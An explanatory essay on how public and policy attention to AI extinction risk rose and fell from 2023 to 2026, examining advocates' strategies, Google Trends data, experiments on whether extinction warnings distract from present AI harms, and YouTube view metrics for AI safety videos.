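In June 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies global risks at Cambridge, warned other advocates that their efforts might have been "too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. But when he talked to colleagues outside the field, they often seemed to think the danger was close.

He asked his readers to imagine 2028. AI has brought many benefits, along with the harms that researchers of bias and surveillance had predicted, but nothing close to extinction. The "2023 furore" now looks a bit silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that warned of economic collapse, does to many people today. The scientists who signed statements and the politicians who staked their reputations on the issue are embarrassed. Yet the most dangerous period is only beginning, and advocates have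 to persuade people who remember the last warning as a false alarm.

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think it had been wrong to raise the alarm, and he accepted that an early start might be necessary. He wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive and that it could well take more than a decade. They could still explain that the work had to start now because the danger might come sooner, some present choices would have lasting effects, and the problems would take a long time to solve.

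He also told them not to gloat, since they might lose the public debate again within five years. He warned them not to assume that AI researchers now agreed with them, because most of those researchers probably still did not. He said they should not antagonise researchers of present harms, who were quite likely to look right in five years and already supported some of the same measures, such as outside testing and liability rules. He also advised them to plan for the possibility that the issue would become embarrassing for the politicians who had spoken up.

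One reader replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years off, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would think the advocates of 2023 had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader also assumed that AI would keep improving, but expected people who benefited from it and saw no disaster to conclude that it was safe.

Attention fell before 2028. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), released on 24 March, featured Nate Soares, who had written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In their introduction, the hosts recalled the pause letter and the touring "godfathers" of AI, then said, "And then: we moved on." They said that people had started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday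 parties, but that Soares had not moved on.

This resembles the second reader's prediction, but a subject can become less fashionable without being discredited, and there is little sign that the signers of 2023 looked foolish. In the autumn of 2025, five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported that unprompted awareness in the Observatory's American surveys had doubled from 12 percent in mid-2023.

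Governments are harder to judge. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but he had promised to do so because he thought it held back innovation, not because of the kind of embarrassment Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind.

Attention returned in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation post spread widely. Fortune reported that AI was already a political problem for the industry by then. Over the summer, two governors from opposing parties who had welcomed data centres, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had moved to pause or restrict them. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Much of that opposition may have nothing to do with extinction, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to stay on good terms with people who have other complaints about AI.

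So the subject lost attention for a while, but people were still willing to listen. This only partly tests his warning, which applies only if dangerous AI takes more than a decade to arrive.

### Risk awareness moments

Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about alarm that came too early. That spring, Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities had asked what alarm could achieve once it came. He defined a risk awareness moment as a point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". An extreme measure might be a strict national law or an international agreement, with downsides that most people would have thought unacceptable beforehand.

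Who the relevant people are depends on the measure. If three companies could agree among themselves to stop training larger models, the moment would only have to reach the people who run them. A law would require the moment to reach officials and legislators, and perhaps voters. Guest deliberately left open what would cause the concern. An AI system might do serious damage, which people in the field call a warning shot, or a popular book might change people's minds.

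He also gave reasons why such a moment might achieve little. Officials might not be able to put good rules in place quickly enough. Someone who had just understood how powerful AI could become might decide that the benefits, such as much longer lives, were worth the risk. Two countries might each want a limit but reject one for fear that the other would cheat.

Guest thought several groups had moved closer to such a moment in the previous six months, but he was cautious about the evidence. The pause letter had 1,404 signatures when he wrote, many from people who were not computer scientists. A single machine-learning conference in 2021 had 30,000 attendees, more than 20 times as many.

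A moment makes strong measures possible but not certain, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether one happened. No government paused AI development in 2023. Perhaps concern never rose high enough, or perhaps it did and governments chose milder measures such as Biden's order. The idea is more useful for planning, because it gives a reason to write proposals before people want them. Barten had complained that almost nobody had done so.

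The time available could also be very short, because an AI system capable of frightening a government into action may be only slightly less capable than one that nobody can stop. Rob Miles, a British maker of videos about AI safety, compares people who insist on a warning shot to the police chief in *The Simpsons* who won't help until he sees the knife in the victim's back, though not too deep. He thinks every system might be either too clumsy to frighten anyone or too capable for people to survive.

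### How the work changed for Rob Miles

Miles had explained AI safety on YouTube for years before ChatGPT, in videos with millions of views. In 2024 he released *AI Ruined My Year*, about what had happened since his previous video. According to a summary by NeatNit, a viewer who recommended it on a discussion site, Miles said that his work had mostly been a fun and interesting hobby but had suddenly become really important, and that he found it scary to have some influence over how things turned out. In *The urgent need for AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) called the video a touchingly personal account of events that had forced Miles into "some pretty deep soul searching".

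Miles also discussed the researchers who wanted to slow AI down and the abilities that had alarmed them. GPT-4 could pass versions of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must work out that Sally will look for a toy where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. GPT-3.5 failed when someone changed the names and objects. A critic replying to NeatNit objected that the test was in GPT-4's training data, so a correct answer showed only that the model had recognised a familiar puzzle. The changed details make simple memorisation less likely but do not show that the model understands minds as people do.

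The same critic took Miles's main point to be that the Overton window had shifted, and thought this was bad news if the cause was a false belief about chatbots, because politicians might then neglect biased hiring software and faulty facial recognition. Someone can accept that concern and still agree with Miles about the long-term risk, because the argument for that risk does not depend on the Sally-Anne test.

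Miles described the personal change in more detail in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira. He recalled trying a couple of years earlier to take in the danger emotionally and finding it "kind of paralyzing", partly because he might have a real role in what happened. He compared it to a school group project in which a pupil realises that the team is not up to the job and must either do everything alone or accept failing.

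His work had also become more political, "but small p political". Technical questions still interested him most, but he had come to think that the outcome depended more on what people did. He was planning more videos answering bad arguments he kept hearing.

The two men disagreed about how far the message had spread. When Miles tells strangers that he makes videos about AI, they often ask whether the videos are about how it will kill everyone. People seem surprised when Shapira says he fears extinction soon, and they do not treat it as a current event. Both impressions can be accurate, just as many people can express concern when a survey asks about AI risk while few mention it unprompted.

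### Insiders or the public

Miles thinks people who understand the danger should join AI companies' safety teams, so that someone who understands it is present when the companies make decisions. Shapira would rather most of them went into government and public campaigning. He accuses the companies of "tractability washing", by which he means that hiring a safety team gives the impression that a team can solve the problem in time, so outsiders see less reason to demand that the company stop.

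Miles replied that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Since the companies exist anyway, he said, their safety teams should include brave people who will not pretend it is easy. But he was disappointed by how many safety staff had left "under a cloud" and kept quiet, often because they had signed agreements not to talk or stood to lose their stock options. That weakens his case, which depends on insiders being willing to speak. Shapira's case also has a gap, because a company without worried employees might carry on with less careful ones.

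They also disagreed about tone. Shapira wants more people to sound as frightened as they claim to be. Miles agrees that somebody should be "screaming and shouting", but thinks many of his viewers would stop listening if he did it himself. He also fears that a large, excited audience will hear only that AI could be extremely powerful. He has to convince people of that before he can explain why AI could be dangerous, and some of them miss the danger and try to build it faster.

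Barten's best argument for going to the public early concerned a more moderate-sounding alternative to a pause, in which companies keep training larger models, test each one for dangerous abilities and stop if they find any. Barten pointed out that stopping then is also a pause, only a later one. It would still require the cooperation of thousands of employees, agreements between countries and public support, which nobody can arrange in the week after a bad test result.

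Barten's account of why laws fail is less convincing. He estimated public awareness at around 15 percent and blamed low awareness for the failure of bills such as California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. But the legislature passed that bill even without widespread public concern, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. More concern might have made the veto politically riskier. Barten also runs an organisation that exists to raise awareness, so he has an interest in people accepting his explanation.

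*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another forum post, also blames low awareness, but mainly among the people who shape and enforce AI policy. It argues that most of them do not believe the problem exists, so good safety practices go unused. This suggests that private meetings with officials would help more than videos for the public. In practice, the two approaches overlap. Barten's group found that informing a few journalists and other opinion leaders in person, sometimes over drinks, worked well because those people then informed others.

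By 2026 several safety groups were paying to reach a much wider public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that they were approaching science educators and popular creators, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium. ControlAI, a British non-profit, has worked with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The videos on its own channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid a creator to make got 1.6 million.

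## What Google searches show

A search is better evidence of public curiosity than an article because people type their own searches, while editors choose what goes on a front page and campaigners can pay for a video. Google publishes data on what people look up, but not on how many searches they make or why.

### How the search index works

The Google Trends website has data going back to 2004. It uses only a sample of searches because, according to Google, the full set would take too long to process. The site drops repeated searches by the same person within a short time and divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period. According to the Google News Initiative, which trains journalists, it then divides every point on the graph by the highest one to get a score from 0 to 100.

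If s is a term's share of all searches in a given week, and M is its largest weekly share on the chart, the index for that week is 100 × s ÷ M. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Week | All searches | Searches for "ChatGPT" | Index | Searches for "AI alignment" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 250,000 | 25 | 400 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
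| 3 | 2 billion | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |

In week 2 both terms score 100 on their separate charts, even though people searched for ChatGPT a thousand times as often as AI alignment. In week 3 both fall to 50 because the total number of searches doubled while searches for each term stayed the same. On a shared chart, ChatGPT would peak at 100 and AI alignment at 0.1, which is too low to see.

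The website also rescales the data for each request. A peak that scored 100 in 2023 will score 25 on a later chart if a new peak is four times as high. Google (2025) announced a data service that keeps the same scale across requests, but it does not give absolute numbers either.

Searches for rare terms are harder to measure. If Google sampled one search in every 100, a million searches for ChatGPT would put about 10,000 in the sample, and chance would typically move that number by about 100, or 1 percent. A thousand searches for AI alignment would put only about 10 in the sample, with a typical chance variation of about 3, or 30 percent. The index for the rarer term could rise or fall by a third even if people's searches had not changed.

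Google Trends samples for the same term, place and period can differ widely. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) reports a correlation as low as 0.496 between two such samples, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, explain that Google keeps the same sample for up to 24 hours and draws a new one after midnight, Universal Time. A researcher who downloads a chart twice in one afternoon will therefore get the same result and may wrongly take this as a sign of accuracy.

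To protect people's privacy, Google also gives a score of zero to any term with too few searches, so a zero does not necessarily mean that nobody searched for it. Djorno and colleagues found that the number of zeros in their data on flu-related searches rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024, possibly because Google had changed its method. An earlier change, in January 2022, raised reported search volumes, so figures from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

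### ChatGPT and AI alignment in early 2023

Comparing a search term with a familiar one is one way around the missing numbers. Stewart (2023) did this in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written for the research group AI Impacts in February 2023. Since ChatGPT's release, Americans had searched for it more than for Taylor Swift or Drake. They had searched for the word game Wordle about three times as much as for ChatGPT, but searches for Wordle had fallen to about a third of their spring 2022 level. ChatGPT was therefore drawing roughly a ninth of the searches that Wordle drew in spring 2022.

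For most of its existence, OpenAI attracted fewer American searches than Blockbuster Video, a rental chain that closed in 2014. After ChatGPT came out, searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold, to around the level of Samsung. Worldwide, searches about AI had been about as common as searches about dinosaurs for most of a decade. They then roughly tripled in less than a year, becoming about as common as searches about birds.

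AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, remained obscure. Searches about it had roughly quadrupled in two years, but Stewart found them only about as common as searches about colonising the moon. Although people had become very curious about ChatGPT, he couldn't tell from the graph whether it had affected searches about alignment.

Some of the fourfold growth may not be real, because the two years include January 2022, when a change in Google's method raised its figures. The comparison with the moon is more reliable, since the change presumably affected both subjects. Even a real fourfold rise can be small in absolute terms. If 500 people a week looked up alignment before and 2,000 did afterwards, the increase would be 1,500 people a week worldwide.

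"Alignment" is also a specialist term. Someone frightened by a news story would be more likely to search for "will AI kill us", which Google Trends may not count as a search about alignment. The site offers both "search terms", which match particular words, and "topics", which group related searches across languages and spellings. Stewart used topics for alignment, which helps, but Google decides which searches a topic includes.

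### The peak in spring 2023

Searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly that spring, between the release of GPT-4 and the extinction statement, and then fell. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), published on the Effective Altruism Forum that December, described interest in the subject as "regressing back to the mean". Interest in the people best known for warning about it had also fallen.

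The index is better at showing when people encountered an idea than what they thought of it, so the fall in searches doesn't show that people decided the danger was exaggerated. Marieke, the invented pharmacist, searched on 31 May because she had just read about the subject. She has no reason to type the same question again in September, whether she has forgotten the warning or still worries about it.

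The timing does matter for an argument that broke out as the peak was passing.

### Did extinction warnings draw attention from present harms?

In June 2023, Meredith Whittaker of Signal complained that a "ghost story" was being used to "hijack attention" from the problem regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, thought a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar appeal in May, two weeks after Hinton left Google.

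That June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial on the subject, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, posted an extract. *Nature* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

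These critics feared that talk of extinction would draw different resources away from present harms. Whittaker was talking about regulation, while Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, was concerned about money and legislators' time. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, feared that speculation would crowd out "proximate challenges". Search data can test only whether the public lost interest in present harms, which is the easiest version of the claim to measure but perhaps not the most important.

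Few people on either side offered evidence. Grunewald credited researchers writing in Noema with at least proposing a mechanism: attention is finite, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. (The researchers were mainly worried about problems outside AI, such as climate change.) But attention to one subject doesn't have to reduce attention to closely related ones. A newspaper reader who spends ten minutes on Hinton might skip the football instead of an article about biased hiring software, or might become curious about AI and read that article too.

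Grunewald disclosed that he works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction. He looked at Google searches from the start of 2022 for 14 subjects, including algorithmic bias, copyright, five critics and five organisations. GPT-4 made people more interested in everything to do with AI, so simply comparing dates would not have been enough. Searches for both extinction and bias could rise when a new model comes out without one causing the other.

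His causal model is meant to remove this effect. In the model, general interest in AI can affect both interest in existential risk and interest in, for example, the Algorithmic Justice League. Interest in existential risk can also affect interest in the League. Each of the three may have other, unobserved causes, which the model assumes are independent of one another. If they are, a researcher can compare weeks with similar overall interest in AI and see whether searches for the League were higher or lower when interest in existential risk was higher.

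He measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each subject's searches normally vary. If the League's index averages 20 and its standard deviation is 10, an effect of +0.3 means that an unusually large rise in existential-risk searches, one standard deviation, goes with a rise in the League's index from 20 to 23. As Grunewald puts it, this is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Four of the 14 estimates had 95 percent intervals that excluded zero. They appear here with two of the others:

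| Subject of searches | Estimated effect of existential-risk interest | 95% interval | Change after the spring of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

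The last column compares the months after the burst of attention with the months between ChatGPT's release and that burst. Searches rose for 11 of the 14 subjects, so the data show no sign of a general collapse of interest in present harms. Grunewald identified copyright as the possible exception in his model, though the estimate for AI ethics is also slightly below zero.

He called the search results weak evidence because the model is certainly not accurate and probably leaves out other shared causes. For example, many articles about the extinction statement quoted a critic. A reader of one might look up both existential risk and Emily Bender, and in the model the search for Bender would count as an effect of interest in existential risk. That may be roughly right here, since the controversy made its critics better known.

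The same weakness can produce a negative result, as with copyright. Searches for copyright were much higher after the spring, when interest in existential risk had faded. If writers sued several AI companies that autumn, for example, copyright searches would rise while existential-risk searches fell. The model's results could then suggest that one had suppressed the other, even though the lawsuits had nothing to do with the decline. Copyright is also such a broad subject that many of the searches must have come from people with no interest in AI, as Grunewald noted.

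He checked the model by testing whether interest in existential risk raised interest in the people who warn about it. The estimated increases were small, at 0.3 standard deviations for Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Max Tegmark and 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, despite his *TIME* article. For Paul Christiano, a less famous researcher, the estimate was −0.1. Since the method barely detects the link between existential risk and Yudkowsky, it could easily miss a real effect on interest in algorithmic bias.

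### Followers, grants and laws

Grunewald's other evidence bears more directly on what Buolamwini and Whittaker feared. Critics focused on present harms seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the spring than before it. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes about exaggerated claims for AI, each had a sudden jump in followers.

The groups did not lose their funding either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder had criticised the pause letter, also received a larger annual grant from Ford that month than in 2021. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the spring. The figures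 also can't show what the groups would have received without the talk of extinction.

Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The summit at Bletchley Park fits the critics' case better. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers argued that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. That division is reasonable if ministers give those processes as much time as they give a summit, but we can't tell from a list of roundtables whether they do.

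Grunewald came to think that whether extinction risk distracts from other problems was beside the point. If extinction is a real possibility, it deserves some attention even if other problems get less, and if the risk is tiny, it deserves almost none even if it distracts from nothing. He wanted the two sides to argue about the size of the risks instead. But governments can't wait for them to agree, so it is still useful to know whether one concern displaces the other.

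### Testing the claim with headlines

An experiment can avoid hidden common causes because researchers decide at random who sees a warning. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the survey website Prolific. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

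In each experiment, one group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing quality would not cause differences between the groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

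The existential headlines worked in the sense that they made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is capable of (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
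| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if it happens (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which would have been very unlikely to arise by chance if it had been the only result tested. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, enough for three or four to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold for significance. The larger experiment in June then found a small increase.

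So the paper's title slightly overstates the findings. Hoes and Gilardi are more accurate in their results, where they say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes also left room for exceptions in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Participants were more worried about present harms to begin with. In June, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about catastrophe, but participants rated the two about equally on impact. This may be partly because the scale stopped at 10, so someone who gave widespread job losses an 8 could rate the end of civilisation only two points higher.

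The experiments come closer than the search data to showing cause and effect, but participants could rate both kinds of harm a 9, whereas an editor with limited space or a senator with limited time has to choose between them. Participants also answered soon after seeing five headlines, and many must have already heard both kinds of warning elsewhere. The results are good evidence that a warning about extinction does not make people stop caring about biased algorithms, but much weaker evidence about how months of such warnings affect a newspaper or a parliament.

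### The jump in the summer of 2025

Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, according to Google Trends, and stayed high for about eight weeks. On 2 August they dropped abruptly to their earlier trend of slow growth.

This is an unusual pattern for public interest. When people react to news, searches usually rise sharply and then decline as the story ages, much as they did after the spring of 2023. Here they rose abruptly, stayed high and then fell abruptly. Random noise is also an unlikely explanation, because it would not push the figures in the same direction for 58 days in a row.

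People who discussed the jump online considered a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems as a possible cause. Companies and officials preparing a response might well have looked up "AI risk". But the consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and people in the discussion noted that its six-week length didn't fit a drop in August. A specialised consultation also seems unlikely to have moved searches that much, though nobody found a better explanation.

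Automated searches are another possibility. Search Engine Journal describes marketers who made thousands of searches for rarely used phrases so that competitors would waste effort on them. Google filters out most irregular activity, but it said in an older version of its FAQ, from September 2025, that it may deliberately leave some in the data, because spammers who saw their searches vanish from Google Trends would know they had been caught.

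Google's own products also generate searches. Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode* explains that when someone enters a question in AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google's search engine, the system runs several searches in the background. A parent who asked whether a homework app was suitable for a child might set off a search for "AI safety" without typing the phrase. By April 2026, Google's FAQ listed AI Mode searches among those Google removes from Google Trends. The September 2025 version did not mention them.

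Such searches may have leaked into the data in June until Google stopped the leak in August, which would explain the sudden start and end. The dates of the FAQ don't prove this, because Google may have been removing AI Mode's searches all along and only mentioned it later.

Several checks could narrow this down:

- **Unrelated terms.** A researcher could chart a few dozen phrases, such as "food safety", "credit risk" and "weather", over the same months. If many of them jumped on 5 June and fell on 2 August, a change in Google's method would be the likeliest cause. If only phrases about AI moved, a general change in method would be less likely.
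- **Everyday wording.** Frightened members of the public would also search for questions such as "is AI dangerous" and for the names of people in the news. A program set to repeat "AI risk" and "AI safety" would leave those searches flat.
- **Countries and weekdays.** The European consultation should have had most effect in Europe. People doing research for work would search less at weekends, so a plateau without any weekly dips would suggest a machine.
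- **Other sources.** Real interest should also have shown up in visits to Wikipedia's articles on AI risk, and there should have been some event in the news that caused it.
- **Fresh samples.** Downloading the chart on several different days would show whether the jump survives in new samples and whether Google has since corrected the old figures.

Automated searches about many AI subjects at once would be the hardest to identify, since on Google Trends alone they could look like a real wave of interest. Google could find out by checking which accounts and products the searches came from. Until somebody does, the summer of 2025 should not count as a second peak in public concern. A false peak would also make the real one in 2023 look smaller on any chart of the phrases that includes those months.

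## What YouTube view counts show

The number under a YouTube video counts plays, and YouTube has changed what it counts as a play twice since spring 2023. View counts are therefore an imperfect measure of how many people went beyond the headlines. They may still show this better than search data, because a search takes a few seconds and some of that spring's interviews with Yudkowsky ran to more than three hours.

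### What YouTube counts

In 2023 YouTube counted a view when it judged that a person, not a computer program, had played the video. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* says the company discards "low-quality playbacks", such as one video streaming in several browser tabs. YouTube never published how long someone had to watch an ordinary video for a view to count. The 30-second minimum that people often cite comes from YouTube's rules for paid advertisements, according to *Explaining YouTube views* (2026) in the advertising trade publication PPC Land.

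Shorts are vertical videos of up to three minutes that people swipe through on their phones. On 31 March 2025, YouTube began to count a view every time a Short starts or restarts, however briefly it plays. On 24 August 2026, it extended this rule to all videos. Many videos play a preview when someone rests a cursor on the thumbnail, and YouTube (2026) confirmed that the first frame of this preview now counts as a view. YouTube calls the older measure "engaged views" and describes it as counting when someone clicks to watch a video or watches past the first seconds.

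| | Ordinary videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 31 March 2025 | A click to watch, or a play that lasts past the first seconds | A play that lasts past the first seconds |
| From 31 March 2025 | No change | Every start or replay |
| From 24 August 2026 | Every start, including automatic previews | Every start or replay |

YouTube did not recalculate old totals, so the total for an interview from 2023 now combines views counted under two different rules. As PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) points out, nothing in the data marks the date of the change. Extinction returned to the news in September 2026, only weeks after the change. If views of videos about it rose that month, some of the rise may have come from counting a cursor resting on a thumbnail as a view.

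Channels can also buy views by running a video as an advertisement. In late 2024, a person generally had to watch 30 seconds of a long skippable advertisement, or click on it, before YouTube counted a view. YouTube has since begun to include views of unskippable advertisements in the public total, so the view count of a warning about AI can now include people who did not choose to watch it.

### People and dates

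A video's view count can still overstate or understate how many people watched it. YouTube may log several views for one person who returns to the video on another device, but only one when a teacher shows it to a class of 25.

The owner of a channel can see an estimate of unique viewers, which is meant to count each person once, even if they use several devices. But according to YouTube's *Understand your unique viewers data*, the estimate covers at most 90 days, so it can't show how many different people have watched a 2023 interview since its release. Adding up the estimates for several videos doesn't give the number of different people who watched them, because someone who watched three is counted three times. The overlap is probably large for AI safety videos. Michaël Trazzi, who hosts a podcast on AI safety and posts clips about it on TikTok, wrote in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety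 Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) that, from talking to viewers, he had the impression that they tend to subscribe to all the channels.

A lifetime total also doesn't show when people watched. For example, in summer 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, released a 34-minute video on its new channel, AI in Context. The video dramatised *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about AI development getting out of control. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported nearly two million views in the first week and 5.1 million by September. The total reached 8.9 million in late December and passed 10 million in 2026, so about four fifths of the views came after the first week.

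The 2023 interviews may have followed a similar course. If one of them has two million views today, it could have had 1.5 million by the end of 2023, or it could have had only 300,000 and gained the rest after people discovered the subject in 2025. Only the higher figure would be evidence of a mass audience in 2023. The channel's owner could find out from the daily view counts, and an archived copy of the page would show the total on the day somebody saved it.

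### Turning views into minutes

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to measure the audience for AI safety videos in more detail, to find out which channels gained the most attention per dollar spent. Chen works at Manifund, a charity-funding platform on which Abramovitch recommends grants. Some of Manifund's most popular projects are AI safety videos, so both men had some interest in finding that videos are good value.

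In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), they used this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give ordinary viewer-minutes. The other three adjust for how much the minutes are worth:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence or resources. Abramovitch suggested that it might be as high as a billion if the only viewer was the president of the United States.
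- **Fidelity** compares how well a video conveys an important message with the average video by Rob Miles, which scores 1. If someone would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, the video scores 0.25.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one that the person doing the scoring wants to spread. Someone who most wants viewers to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video about a pause 0.5.

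The inputs differ greatly in quality:

| Input | Where it came from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Views and length | YouTube's public data | Measured |
| Share watched | Data from creators who replied, otherwise 33 percent | Partly measured, partly guessed |
| Cost | Creators' figures and public grants, plus the value of unpaid work | Partly measured, partly guessed |
| Audience | An informal poll and Abramovitch's impressions | Judgement |
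| Fidelity | Abramovitch's impressions from watching the videos | Judgement |
| Alignment | The scorer's own values | Judgement |

Estimates of total viewing time depend heavily on the assumption that viewers watch 33 percent of a video on average. Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence, *Writing Doom*, had 507,000 views. If viewers watched a third of it on average, the total is about 4.56 million viewer-minutes (507,000 × 27 ÷ 3). Trazzi reported that people watch only 12 percent of his most popular podcasts on average. At that rate, the same 507,000 views would amount to 1.64 million viewer-minutes, little more than a third as many.

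People probably watch a larger share of a short film than of a podcast. The *AI 2027* video is a closer comparison for *Writing Doom*, since it also tells a story and is about as long. Its viewers watched 29 percent of it on average. At that rate, *Writing Doom* would have about 4 million viewer-minutes.

The *AI 2027* video can also be used to check the formula. Multiplying 8.9 million views by 34 minutes and 29 percent gives 1.46 million hours, close to the 1.4 million that YouTube's own data showed. Using the standard 33 percent would have given a figure almost a fifth too high. The formula works well when the share watched is known, and tolerably with the standard share when a video is of ordinary length.

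Opinions about quality can change the result far more. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality score of 0.2. Trazzi multiplied an audience score of 6 by a fidelity score of 0.45 and an alignment score of 1 to get 2.7, more than 13 times as high. He scored his TikTok clips at 2.0, then halved that to 1.0 during the discussion after looking again at other channels' scores, without any new information about the viewers.

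Abramovitch invited people to enter their own scores, which is the right way to use such a formula. A donor has good reason to care whether a video reaches computer science students or retired dentists. But the adjustments don't help show how many people heard the warning, because each viewer counts equally for that purpose, so the plain viewer-minutes are more useful here.

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 8. These comparisons overstate the channels' advantage because the figures for wages and advertising aren't adjusted for quality. A channel with a quality score of 3 and 150 adjusted minutes per dollar gets 50 unadjusted minutes, which is still about five times what paying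 people to watch would buy.

### Corrections from the creators

The study also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025). (GiveWell compares charities by how much good they do per dollar.) Several of the creators the study ranked replied there with their own figures. Most thought they deserved a higher place, but some of their corrections were about simple matters of fact.

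Trazzi objected that the study's figure for minutes watched on his TikTok clips was too low by a factor of ten. By his count, people had watched them for 4.15 million minutes between mid-June and 10 September, or about 160 ordinary viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch answered that he had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes, received a number of views, and had to estimate the rest. Trazzi replied that TikTok has no easy way to look up total watch time and that Abramovitch had asked on the day the study was due to appear.

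They also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi put it at $8,000, for four weeks of work under a grant of $2,000 a week. Abramovitch put it at $26,000 because he counted all 13 weeks since the first clip, paid or not. He had counted every creator's unpaid time, since otherwise anyone could look efficient by working for nothing. The score of 160 uses Abramovitch's $26,000. Using Trazzi's $8,000 instead would raise it to about 520.

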